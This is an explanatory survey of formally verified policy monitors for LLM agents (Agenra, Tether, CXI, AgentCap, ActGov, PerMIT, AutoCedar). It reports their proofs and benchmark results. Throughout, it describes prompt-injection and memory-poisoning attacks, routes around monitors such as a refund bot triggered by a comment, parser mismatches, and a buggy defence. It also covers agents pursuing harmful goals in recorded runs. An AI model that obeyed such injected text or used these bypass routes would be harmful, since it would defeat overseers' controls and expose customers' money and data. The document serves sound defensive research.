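Shivakumar and colleagues tested the method on 51 changes to small policies. The tests included all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions, as well as changes to quotas, resources, arguments and lookups. A separate program explored every run and found that 21 changes preserved all workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21, using the general theorems for 16 and custom simulations for 5, and none of the 30. The researchers confirmed each lost workflow by replaying it.

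The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the results can't be used to estimate how often Agenra could certify a real company's changes. They also tested a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder that had raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. Agenra certified the change, but its model doesn't account for Dyad restoring quota when a message fails or resetting it after a certain time. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages within one period. A change that Agenra doesn't certify may still be harmless, because the method can't certify every change that preserves workflows.

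The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. The monitor must finish handling one call before it starts the next. Tools, content scanners and human reviewers must give the same results under both policies. The Python code that translates the policy for Lean must be correct. If it dropped the `quota` line from a contract, for example, Lean would check the wrong policy.

In tests with live agents, Agenra blocked attacks no better than a guard the researchers had written by hand for the task. Without a guard, the attacks made the open-weight model Qwen send out a private report in 15 of 20 runs, but with either guard it never did. Qwen completed its real task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs, with or without a guard. Agenra's advantage over the handwritten guard is that its language puts limits in declarations that software can analyse when they change.

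### Labels, lattices and joins

Counting actions doesn't help with rule D, which depends on what an email contains. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave this problem a mathematical form that both Agenra and Tether use. Each file, message or value has a security label that records how sensitive its contents are. The flow relation A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow into something labelled B.

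For rule D, the label could be the set of customers whose data an item contains. Dana's file has the label {Dana}, and a blank email template has the empty set, {}. The flow relation is then "is a subset of". If the agent combines Dana's file with Mallory's, the result contains data about both, so its label must be {Dana, Mallory}. This label is the join of {Dana} and {Mallory}, written {Dana} ⊔ {Mallory}. In general, the join of A and B is the lowest label that both may flow into:

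> A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B
>
> if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C

A lattice is a set of labels in which every two labels have a join and a meet, the highest label that may flow into both. The sets of customers form a lattice, and so do the four levels Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret, where the join of two levels is the higher one. A label can also combine several lattices, for instance to record both how confidential data is and whether it comes from a trusted source.

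With sets of customers as labels, the company can state rule D more precisely. The agent may email text to Dana only if the text's label is a subset of {Dana}, and to anyone outside the company who isn't a customer only if the label is {}. Dana can then receive her own records, which the literal wording of the rule would have prevented.

Denning showed that the flow relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise, a program could use two permitted steps to move data somewhere that the policy forbids sending it directly. With a transitive relation, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure, so a monitor with accurate labels only has to check the next action.

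Information can also flow without being copied. In Denning's example, a program sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment. Such flows are a serious problem with a language model, because anything the model reads may influence anything it writes.

A monitor can therefore give the agent's context, the text the model has seen, its own label. Each time the agent reads something, the monitor joins that item's label to the context's label, and anything the agent then writes gets the combined label. After the agent reads both Dana's and Mallory's files, its context has the label {Dana, Mallory}, and it can't email either of them. The company could avoid this by starting a new session for each customer.

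Some tasks require lowering a label. Agenra lets the application declare that a particular tool does this, such as one that extracts the public fields from a private report. The monitor then labels the tool's output Public because of that declaration, so the label is wrong if the tool leaves a secret in the output.

### Following files through shell commands

Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, applies labels to agents that run shell commands. A call to a refund tool names its recipient, but a shell command may start a script that reads and writes any number of files. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the requests that the command's programs make to the operating system. It holds outgoing network traffic until the policy allows it. It translates these observations into 11 kinds of abstract action and checks them against the policy.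 If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the changes.

Tether's state consists of the context's label, the agent's level of privilege, and a label for every file and network host. Four of the abstract actions change the labels as follows:

| Abstract action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read file f | The context's label becomes its join with f's label |
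| Write to file f | f's label becomes its join with the context's label |
| Copy file f to file g | g receives f's label, joined with the label of g's folder |
| Upload file f to a host | No change |

Copying a file doesn't change the context's label, because the model never sees the contents. An agent can therefore move sensitive files without losing the ability to do other work.

The example of the two uploads shows how the labels change. The company's inventory, `servers.csv`, has the label Sensitive, and every other file is Public. In simplified form, the policy allows an upload only if the file's label is Public:

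| Step | Abstract action inferred by Tether | Label of `report.txt` beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` to an outside site | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Public | Allow, and change the label of `report.txt` to Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` to the same site | Sensitive | Deny |

If the inventory passed through several temporary files first, the label would follow it through every copy. One rule therefore covers chains of any length, whereas a rule about past events, as in Dogwood, has to describe each length separately. The agent can still upload a different report that it copied from a public template.

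Tether can't always determine whether data passed from one file to another. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. This avoids missing real flows but sometimes labels harmless files as sensitive. No proof covers the translation into abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating random sequences of file operations with known flows, running them as real commands, and comparing Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones.

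### Seven properties of every run

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, so a reader can't easily tell what the rules achieve together. Because the policy is written as Lean code, the definition that the monitor runs is also the one that the proofs are about. The researchers proved seven invariants, which are properties that hold throughout every run the policy allows, whatever its length:

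- Data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context.
- Once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't raise its level of privilege.
- The agent can't change, create or delete a protected system file, unless the policy exempts that file.
- Once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't change even the exempted files, apart from caches.
- Secret data reaches only local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
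- No data reaches a host on the blocklist.
- If the policy has an allowlist of hosts, the agent can contact only those hosts, the local network and the application's own services.

The definition of a join does most of the work in proving the main part of the first invariant:

> If the context's label is at most Sensitive at the start, it is at most Sensitive after every allowed run.

The proof is by induction on the length of the run:

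1. Before the first action, the claim is true by assumption.
2. Suppose that it is true after some number of actions. Of the 11 abstract actions, only reading a file and receiving a network response change the context's label.
3. The policy allows these two actions only if the label of the file or host is at most Sensitive.
4. The new label is the join of two labels that are both at most Sensitive. By the definition of a join, it is also at most Sensitive.
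5. The claim therefore remains true after the next action, and so after every run.

The full invariant also covers data that moves between files. Nothing labelled Secret at the start may reach the context through any chain of actions, so the proof must show that data keeps its Secret label when it moves.

A language model wrote the Lean proofs. The user specifies the starting conditions and a bad state, and the model tries to write either a proof that no run reaches that state or a sequence of actions that leads to it. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and the sequence can be checked against the policy's definition. If the model finds neither, the question remains open.

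For these invariants, a proof from an untrusted author is far more useful than it was for rule A, because an overseer can't evaluate a policy on infinitely many runs. The overseer still has to read the seven invariants and the definitions they use, but not the proofs. The proofs are about the whole policy, so Lean can check them before the agent starts. At run time, Tether only evaluates each action, without constructing a proof.

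Like any monitor that watches a single run, Tether can't guarantee properties that compare several runs. *PerMIT* (2026) obtains one such property for agents with long-term memory by withholding untrusted memories from its protected model, which still receives memories that have gone through an endorsement process. The Lean proof compares two runs with the same endorsed memories and different untrusted ones, and shows that the protected model observes the same things in both. Like Agenra's proofs, it uses a simulation that matches the runs step by step. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so it doesn't depend on the model's behavior, but it covers only the part of the system that serves a single user.

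### Tether on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, one for system administration and one for software engineering. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to review proposed commands. They ran Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

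| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

When its instructions included the policy, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether but missed more than a tenth of the harmful ones. It could also give different verdicts on the same run, whereas Tether's Lean policy always gives the same verdict for the same labels and actions.

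Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and 7 from contact with hosts not mentioned in the task. The researchers regard these 57 as correct applications of the policy, and suggest that a later version could ask the user instead. The other 17 came from commands that opened secret files without necessarily using their contents, such as a search of the whole disk. The runs were recordings, so the test couldn't measure whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task after Tether blocked it.

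The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether could model. The researchers excluded runs with background processes or database operations that Tether can't follow, and runs they couldn't replay faithfully. They say that 28.2% of runs in the administration benchmark and 22.1% in the software benchmark require a judgement about content, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all runs or only of those outside the main test. For example, an agent may put harmful code into a file it has permission to edit. No rule about labels can distinguish this from a legitimate edit, but a language model that reads the code might, so leaving out such runs favours Tether in the comparison.

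Tether could catch many of the other excluded runs by blocking all background processes and database connections. That would cover another 36.3% of the administration runs and 71.5% of the software runs, but it would also stop an agent whose task needs a database.

The researchers also developed the policy using the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers tested them on benchmark runs, repeating this until the policy no longer blocked too many harmless runs. They set each task's labels and exceptions from its description, without using the harmful goals. But the results still measure how well a tuned policy fits these benchmarks, and the policy will probably make more mistakes on new tasks.

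The seven invariants don't have this weakness, because their proofs don't refer to the benchmarks. Each new version of the policy had to satisfy all seven, so the researchers couldn't reduce false alarms by adopting a rule that let secret data out. The person who set the labels still decided which files deserved the label Secret.

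## Whether the facts in the proof match what happens

A compliance proof assumes facts such as the label on a file or the owner of a ticket. The Lean theorem about Dana's refund, `ruleA 150 31 31 = true`, is about three numbers. It would still be true if ticket 4471 belonged to customer 58, but the company would then have proved something about the wrong case.

Mathematicians can usually prove a theorem without checking whether anything real meets its assumptions. But a surveyor who relies on the angles of a flat triangle adding up to 180 degrees has to check that the ground is flat enough, and an agent's overseer similarly has to check that the facts in the proof match what happens. The proof supports a conclusion about the actual payment only if six further conditions hold, and a monitor that evaluates the policy without a proof depends on the same six.

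### Every action passes the monitor

Suppose the company's help desk has a bot that issues refunds when someone writes `/refund` in a ticket comment. The monitor checks every call to the refund tool but treats comments as harmless text. An attacker sends an email that tricks the agent into adding the comment `/refund 900 mallory`. The bot pays Mallory, and the monitor doesn't check the refund because the agent never called the refund tool.

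*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a monitor, CXI, that requires the company to classify every argument of every tool. A comment counts as harmless only if nothing acts on its text. If a bot issues refunds based on comments, the company has to treat the comment as an action or route the bot's refunds through the monitor too. Other possible bypasses include helper functions, alternative clients for the same service, and scripts that run when a package is installed. CXI's design calls for testing that each known bypass fails, and its guarantee doesn't cover any route that avoids the monitor.

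A company can reduce the risk by giving the payment credentials only to the monitor's gateway, so an agent that finds another route can't use it. But the company still has to account for the bot, which has its own credentials.

### The tool receives the arguments that the monitor checked

An agent could send a call in which `amount` appears twice, first as 150 and then as 5,000. If the monitor's software keeps the first value and the payment tool's keeps the last, the monitor approves 150 and the tool pays 5,000. A similar mismatch between two parsers caused Philipp's solver checker to certify a false claim.

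CXI avoids this by converting the call into a single standard form, which it both checks and executes:

1. It writes a manifest, a record of the tool, the arguments, the account that will run the call, the version of the policy, the state of the relevant data, and a number that it uses only once.
2. For each protected argument (one that affects what the tool does), it checks that the value came from a source with authority over that argument.
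3. If the tool will interpret an argument, as with a code patch or a database command, it checks that a validator has approved the exact effect.
4. It checks that the agent may make this call now, including whether a retry is permitted.
5. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the manifest, and uses up a single-use permission for that digest.
6. It runs the call described in the manifest.

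The resulting contract for a manifest m is:

> if CXI admits m, then Fields(m) and Effects(m) and Invoke(m)

The three parts on the right correspond to steps 2, 3 and 4–5. If anything changes the amount from 150 to 5,000 after the checks, the digest changes too, and the permission no longer matches.

A second refund needs a second permission, which helps with rule C. In 10 test cases with 29 attempts to use a permission, CXI rejected 19 attempts, identified two as repeats, and never admitted the same action twice. CXI can't guarantee that the customer receives the money exactly once, because that also requires the payment service to detect a repeated request.

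Santos-Grueiro states this contract in logical notation and tests it, but no proof assistant has checked it. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized action got through. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 others, CXI couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 nothing had authorized the proposed effect, and in 35 the agent carried out an authorized action but failed the task.

A smaller test used 20 constructed attacks. Tracking only the sources of arguments stopped 12, permissions for individual arguments without the single-use record stopped 10, and the single-use record without argument checks stopped 8. CXI stopped all 20. The attacks were designed to exercise CXI's checks, so the results are weaker evidence that CXI catches every fault than that its checks catch different faults.

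### The facts are still true when the action runs

At 10:00, the monitor reads that ticket 4471 belongs to Dana. At 10:01, a colleague notices that the ticket is filed under the wrong customer and reassigns it to Erin. The proof was correct when the monitor checked it, but the refund to Dana runs at 10:02, when the ticket belongs to Erin.

CXI rejects a manifest if the policy or the recorded state of the data has changed since the check. This catches the reassignment if the manifest covers the ticket's record and CXI compares it with the database just before paying. A short gap remains between the comparison and the payment unless the database and the payment service can do both in a single transaction.

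Another approach is to limit how long an approval lasts. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that issues a signed token for each approved call. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool. In the paper's banking example, a token for a transfer lasts 30 seconds and works once. This leaves less time for the facts to change, but a colleague could still reassign a ticket before the token expires.

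Ciliberto and colleagues' proofs cover every state that could arise before the call runs. They don't help much with ownership, because no refund to Dana complies with the policy both when she owns the ticket and when Erin does.

A fact can also be current but weaker than the policy author intended. AgentCap can require an agent to hold a valid token for one tool before it gets a token for another. But requiring an identity-check token before any refund wouldn't enforce rule B, because the token shows only that the agent was allowed to run the check, not that Dana passed it.

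### Each fact comes from a source entitled to state it

With AWS's gateway, the agent may have to supply the ticket's owner as an argument. Suppose Mallory writes in an email that she owns ticket 4471, and the agent enters her as both owner and recipient. Rule A allows the refund because the two match. A signature on the email would show who sent it, but not that Mallory is allowed to decide who owns a ticket.

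AgentCap checks where such arguments come from. The company marks `owner` and `recipient` as protected, the user's instructions and the ticket database as trusted, and the text of emails as untrusted. The monitor records the values each source supplies during the run. It finds Mallory's name only in the email, so it rejects the call. It would accept Dana's name even if the email also mentioned her, because the database supplies it.

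AgentCap checks the value but not the role it plays. If the user wrote "refund Dana and tell Mallory that her parcel is late", Mallory's name would appear in a trusted source, so AgentCap would probably accept her as the recipient of the refund. CXI is stricter because it can authorize a value from untrusted text for only one argument. For example, a file path from an error log can be used as the path argument, but it can't determine which tool is called or count as an approval.

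CXI also checks what influenced a choice. If an untrusted email persuades the agent to pick Mallory from the company's own customer list, CXI rejects the choice because the email influenced it, even though her name comes from a trusted source. To prevent this, CXI can have an open-weight model write each protected argument separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted data and values released for that argument. With a commercial model, one call reads the untrusted text and extracts specific facts, and a separate step that never receives the text produces the protected arguments. The company can't inspect what happens inside the provider's system.

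Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 46%, 5% | 74%, 75% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33%, 0% | 76%, 75% |
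| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23%, 9% | 74%, 62% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12%, 0% | 73%, 65% |

The researchers ran each test once, using policies they had written from the tool and task descriptions. Some of the remaining attacks only needed the agent to write a particular reply, which a monitor of tool calls doesn't check. Others used arguments the policy didn't protect, or values from fields nobody had labelled. In the last two groups, AgentCap correctly applied a policy that had gaps.

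### Facts that a language model supplies

A policy can't directly judge a long run full of emails and documents. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, reduce the run and the proposed call to a small set of records, each with a fixed list of possible values. For Dana's refund, some of these records could look like this:

| Record | Value | How ActGov obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund tool allowed for this task? | Yes | Ordinary code |
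| Is a required approval still outstanding? | No | Ordinary code, from the history |
| Where did the recipient come from? | The ticket database | A language model chooses from a list |
| Does the recipient match the intended one? | Yes | A logical combination of other records |

The records have finitely many values, so before anyone uses the policy, the solver Z3 can check that a safety property, such as "never pay a recipient who came from an untrusted source", holds for every combination of those values. At run time, ActGov only has to fill in the records and evaluate the policy.

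The solver doesn't check how ActGov fills in the records. Mallory could format part of her email to look like an entry from the ticket database, and the language model might then classify her name as coming from there. Given that false record, the policy would correctly allow a refund. The fake directory entry in Kekatos and colleagues' tests exploited a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues limit the model to choosing from fixed values, so it can't make the final decision, but it can still choose the wrong value.

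In tests with four models, no attack succeeded against ActGov on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn, whose tasks require agents to act on information they find along the way. However, only 3% to 11% of attacks succeeded without any defence, and the benchmarks' attacks target the agent rather than the model that fills in the records. The results therefore provide little evidence of how ActGov would cope with an attacker who knew how it worked.

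ActGov also reduced the number of harmless tasks that agents completed. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, the completion rate fell from 77% to 60%. When the researchers instead used the policy they had developed for AgentDojo on AgentDyn, it still blocked every attack, but the completion rate fell to 10%.

### Facts from an agent's memory

Memory makes it easier to lose track of where a fact came from. Suppose Mallory claims in an email in May that Dana's refunds now go to account 7788, and the agent saves this. When Dana asks for a refund in June, the agent finds the account number in its own notes, with nothing to show that it came from Mallory.

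The system in *PerMIT* stores every item with a label for its source. The protected model receives untrusted items only as handles, which are references that don't reveal the contents. If the model passes a handle to a sensitive tool, the system displays the exact value, its source and the tool, and asks the user to approve it. A Lean proof establishes a property called Action Integrity:

> Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user approved, character for character, for that tool.

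The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. Adding untrusted items to memory gives no new authority, and neither does anything the model writes. A sensitive argument is therefore allowed only if the user typed it, approved it for this tool earlier, or approves it now. A handle always requires a new approval, even if its contents match something the user has already approved.

The theorem assumes that labels record the true source, that stored items don't change, that the display is accurate, and that users approve only values they want the tool to use. Each approval is tied to one value and one tool, but not to a purpose, time or combination of arguments. For example, an employee could approve the amount 180 for one customer's refund and account 7788 for another's. If both approvals remain in memory, the agent could later send 180 to account 7788 without asking, and Action Integrity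 would still hold even though nobody approved that payment.

In tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction that takes effect in a later session, up to 80% of attacks succeeded against four models with ordinary memory and no defence. With PerMIT, at most 10% succeeded when the system approved every request automatically, and none did when a language model decided which requests to approve. So few attacks succeeded with automatic approval that the reviewing models had few left to stop. They rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests, depending on the models.

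PerMIT can also let users share approvals. Once enough people have endorsed an item (10 in the main example), it can be used without further confirmation. Its developers calculate that each attempt to get a malicious item approved this way has at most a 0.9% chance of succeeding, if each honest reviewer has at least a 60% chance of recognising that it is malicious and the attacker controls two identities. They proved this bound on paper, and the 60% is an illustrative assumption. The risk is higher if many reviewers use the same language model and make the same mistakes.

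### The tool does what its description says

According to its description, the refund tool pays the given amount. Suppose its code also adds a delivery charge of 12 for cancelled orders. The agent requests a refund of 195 for a cancelled order, and the monitor checks that 195 is within the limit of 200. The tool then pays 207, which exceeds the limit.

CXI addresses this for tools whose effects it can calculate in advance. For a code patch, it records the starting version of the project, the files affected, and their contents before and after. It allows only that change, so the same patch needs a new approval if the project has changed since. For refunds, a company could ask the payment service for the total including charges and apply rule A to that total. The company would still have to trust the service to charge what it quoted.

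Tether infers what a shell command did from its system calls before making any file changes permanent. A company can't do this with an outside bank because it can't observe the bank's software or hold the result in a temporary copy.

### The unproved code works

Trojan Hippo includes a defence called "provable policy", which blocks outgoing emails once the agent has read untrusted content. The benchmark's original tests reported no successful attacks against it. When PerMIT's developers ran the supplied code with the model GLM-5, 4 of 40 attacks succeeded in two of the memory configurations.

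The cause was a mistake in the code around the policy. Two components kept separate records of whether the agent had read anything untrusted. The function that searched emails updated one record, but the function that sent emails checked the other, so an agent could read a malicious email through a search and still send messages. The same mistake could break rule D if opening a customer's file updated the monitor's record but searching the files did not.

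PerMIT's own theorem has a similar limit, because it covers an interpreter written in Lean and doesn't establish that a deployed system behaves the same way. Its proofs about requests that handle several items at once are only partly machine-checked. Agenra narrows the gap between proof and deployed system by running compiled Lean functions, but it still relies on unproved Python code to translate its policies. Random testing like that used for Cedar might have caught the fault in the email defence by reading an email through each available function and then trying to send one.

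### What a company can prove, test or only trust

A new tool or software update can break a condition that held the day before. For each condition, a company can combine proofs with tests, but something always remains to be trusted:

| Condition | What a proof can establish | What tests can support | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the monitor | A program with a complete formal model has no route around its monitor | Known bypasses fail in a particular installation | Nobody has overlooked or added a route |
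| The tool receives the checked arguments | The monitor releases only the call it approved | The monitor and the tool interpret calls in the same way | The function that computes digests |
| The facts are current | The action complies in every state within stated limits | Records rarely change between the check and the call | Those limits and the clock |
| Each fact has an entitled source | Untrusted values can't reach a protected argument without approval | A model usually identifies sources correctly | The labels and the sources themselves |
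| The tool does what its description says | The tool's source code meets a formal description | An outside service behaves as documented in sample calls | The service's behaviour in all other calls |
| The unproved code works | A further component is correct | A program agrees with its formal model on many inputs | The compiler, operating system and hardware |

The labels and classifications in the last column are easy to get wrong. Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for the 24 kinds of action in CXI's tests, which have 149 arguments in total. The first audit produced 18 findings, including arguments that could change a tool's effect but weren't marked as such, and approvals written in ordinary language.

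## Whether the policy says what was meant

Even when every fact in a compliance proof is true, the policy may not say what the company meant, and a valid proof then permits the wrong action. Suppose the company's handbook contains the sentence "refund customers up to 200". With *a* for the amount of a new refund, *t* for the total already refunded on the ticket, and *c* for the total already refunded to the customer, the sentence has at least three formal readings:

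> Per refund: a ≤ 200
>
> Per ticket: t + a ≤ 200
>
> Per customer: c + a ≤ 200

If Dana has already received 100 on ticket 4471, and nothing else, two new requests separate the readings:

| New request | Per refund | Per ticket | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to Dana on ticket 4471 | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| 150 to Dana on ticket 4502, a new ticket | Allow | Allow | Deny |

Rule A uses the first reading. The company may never notice the difference between the two readings, because rule C allows only one refund per ticket, so *t* is zero whenever the agent is allowed to pay. If somebody later changes rule C to allow two refunds, the agent can pay 400 on one ticket.

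A solver can prove that the per-customer reading allows the least and the per-refund reading the most, and it can return the requests in the table as evidence. But the formulas don't determine which reading the handbook's author intended. This matters more now that language models translate such sentences into policies.

### A generator and two critics

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, from researchers at the company Sondera, describes one way of doing this for agents. Autoformalization means having software translate ordinary prose into formal statements. The system works as follows:

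1. A program derives a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes rules based on the schema, the agent's instructions and the company's policy documents.
3. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, rules that have no effect, and rules that conflict.
4. A "soft critic", made of two calls to a smaller model, judges whether the rules mean the same as the original text.
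5. The generator revises the rules in response to the critics' objections.

If the schema has fields for the totals, all three refund readings are valid Cedar, and the hard critic would accept any of them. But the schema will probably lack those fields, because a refund tool takes a ticket, a recipient and an amount. The generator could then write only the first reading, and nobody would notice the ambiguity.

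The Sondera researchers tested the system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so an earlier research group had written one with 88 rules by expanding a draft from GPT-5.2. That group also hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules. The Sondera researchers generated Cedar rules from the same policy text, added others that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from the earlier group's code, and replayed recorded runs through the combined rules.

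With the handwritten checks in place, no run violated any of the 23 rules they covered. The Cedar policy still blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs in which the prompt tried to make the agent break the rules. The researchers conclude that their policy covers more of the 88 rules, which is probably true. But it also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, only one fewer than a policy that denied every change would have blocked.

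There is no reference that identifies which runs the policy should have blocked. Only the soft critic compared the rules with the meaning of the text, and it is a language model that may misread a sentence in the same way as the generator. The researchers say their test measures coverage, not how useful the agent remains. They also warn that developers turn off protections that are too strict.

### A target that a reviewer approves

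*AutoCedar* presents a system that fixes the meaning of the requirements before a model writes the policy. It does this with two kinds of reference policy. A floor contains requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling contains every request that the final policy may allow:

> requests in the floors ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ requests in the ceiling

For refunds, the floor could contain every refund of at most 200 to the ticket's owner, and the ceiling every refund of at most 200. The policy could then either allow or deny a refund of 150 to the owner's husband. If the requirements list every permitted case, the floor and ceiling coincide and leave no such choice. When it is unclear from the text whether the list is complete, AutoCedar asks a human or language-model reviewer.

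A model turns each requirement into a short Cedar condition. The reviewer sees the condition in plain English beside the original sentence and approves or rejects it. AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions, so the reviewer doesn't write them. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it against the floors and ceilings. If a check fails, the model receives feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with a counterexample.

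Most of the difficulty lies in the plan and its underlying schema. Writing the final policy is easier because, according to the paper, anyone could join the calculated floors together and get a policy that passes.

In the paper's example, a musician shares an album and the requirements let "band members" download its tracks. A schema that gives each user a role, such as "band member", would let members of any band download the album. Linking the album to its own band in the schema would prevent this. No later check can detect that the link is missing, because every check uses the schema's vocabulary. The missing refund totals are the same kind of mistake.

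AutoCedar's developers first tested it on CedarBench, their collection of 221 tasks that already include a schema and a plan. With each of two models, it produced a passing policy for every task, in fewer than three attempts on average. This is good evidence that a model can meet a formal target with a solver's help, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the target is right.

For a second test, the developers built 200 cases, each with a correct "gold" policy, and gave the same model, GPT-6-Luna, the requirement and the schema. The model matched the gold policy in 132 cases (66%) when it wrote the policy directly and in 178 (89%) when it used AutoCedar.

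AutoCedar finished 197 policies, and the solver certified that each one complied with its plan. But 19 of them, about one in ten, differed from the gold policy because the plan was wrong. In 16 of these, the plan's floors required access that the gold policy denies. In two, its ceiling excluded access that the gold policy allows, and one plan had both faults.

The developers could count these errors only because they had started from the formal version. They designed the rules, used a program to compile them into the gold policy, and then had a language model rewrite them as prose. A company starts with the prose, and a sentence in it may never have had one exact meaning. The developers also concede that their prose is more explicit than real requirements.

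For a more realistic test, AutoCedar's developers used existing requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and health records. Other researchers had annotated the rules in these texts, and the developers derived 316 requests with expected decisions from the annotations. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation produced schemas that could express 253 requests and policies that decided only 109 of those correctly. Nearly all of its errors were in the health records, where its schema used actions too broad to capture important distinctions.

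The developers have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers, although its guarantee depends on their review. They did show 14 people pairs of policy excerpts and ask which one handled a particular request better. The participants chose AutoCedar's version in 82 of 98 answers. However, choosing the better of two policies is easier than noticing that a single policy is wrong when there is no other to compare it with.

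### Training a model against the checker

AutoCedar needs a plan and several model calls for every policy. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) trained small models to write correct policies in one attempt, using the solver's result as a reward. All three also worked on AutoCedar.

Their main example shows why an exact checker is useful. A finance manager may make a payment only during business hours, and the invoice must have been approved unless she sends the request from the corporate network. A natural translation has two permit rules, one for approved invoices during business hours and one for requests from the corporate network. The second rule omits the business-hours condition, so a manager on the corporate network can make a payment at midnight. The solver rejects this translation and can return the midnight payment as a counterexample.

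The researchers built 5,800 such scenarios in 44 subject areas. They sampled combinations of rules, had GPT-5.5 write them up as requirements, and used AutoCedar, also running on GPT-5.5, to produce the schemas, plans and target policies. Plans average about eight checks.

Training had two stages. First, the models learned to imitate 4,386 of the target policies. Then, for 1,039 other scenarios, they wrote eight policies each and learned from the result:

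> reward = 1 if the policy is valid and passes every check, and 0 otherwise
>
> advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes policies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight policies pass, each of those two has an advantage of about 1.6 and each of the others about −0.5. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. All eight failed in 39% of the groups with the smaller model and 33% with the larger one.

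The best of the six methods that the researchers tried, RAISE-OC, gives the model hints in these cases. It selects up to four of the checks that the failed policies violated most often, and adds the description of each, with a counterexample if there is one, to a separate copy of the prompt. The model then writes eight new policies. During training, RAISE-OC multiplies the weight of each word fragment by a correction:

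> probability of the fragment without the hint ÷ probability with the hint

The model therefore learns little from steps it would have taken only because of the hint. After training, it receives no hints.

The table shows how many of 375 new scenarios each model solved in one attempt:

| Model | Prompt only | After imitation | With the pass-or-fail reward added | With RAISE-OC added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
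| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.7% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.8% | 46.4% | 44.8% | 48.0% |

Authorization therefore resembles mathematics in that a model can practise against a checker that gives exact answers. But most of the improvement came from imitation. The simple reward added almost nothing to the smaller model and made the larger one slightly worse. RAISE-OC added 15 solved scenarios for the smaller model and six for the larger, but the researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain part of the difference.

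The checker's explanations helped more when the model could use them directly to revise its policy. After imitation training, the smaller model solved 64% of the scenarios when it could revise its policy once after seeing the failed checks and counterexamples, but 45% when it was told only that the policy had failed.

The comparison with the two frontier models is harder to interpret. Both wrote valid Cedar for more than 97% of the scenarios, and their most common error was allowing too much. But the plans used to grade them came from the same process as the training data, so the trained models may have learned how AutoCedar tends to interpret ambiguous requirements, while the frontier models did not have that training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 helped to write the plans and still solved only 38% of the scenarios.

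The payment example shows how such ambiguities can arise, since it could be unclear whether the exception for the corporate network also lifts the restriction on business hours. According to the plan, it does not. The researchers clarified the wording of the requirement for publication, and the printed version is explicit on this point.

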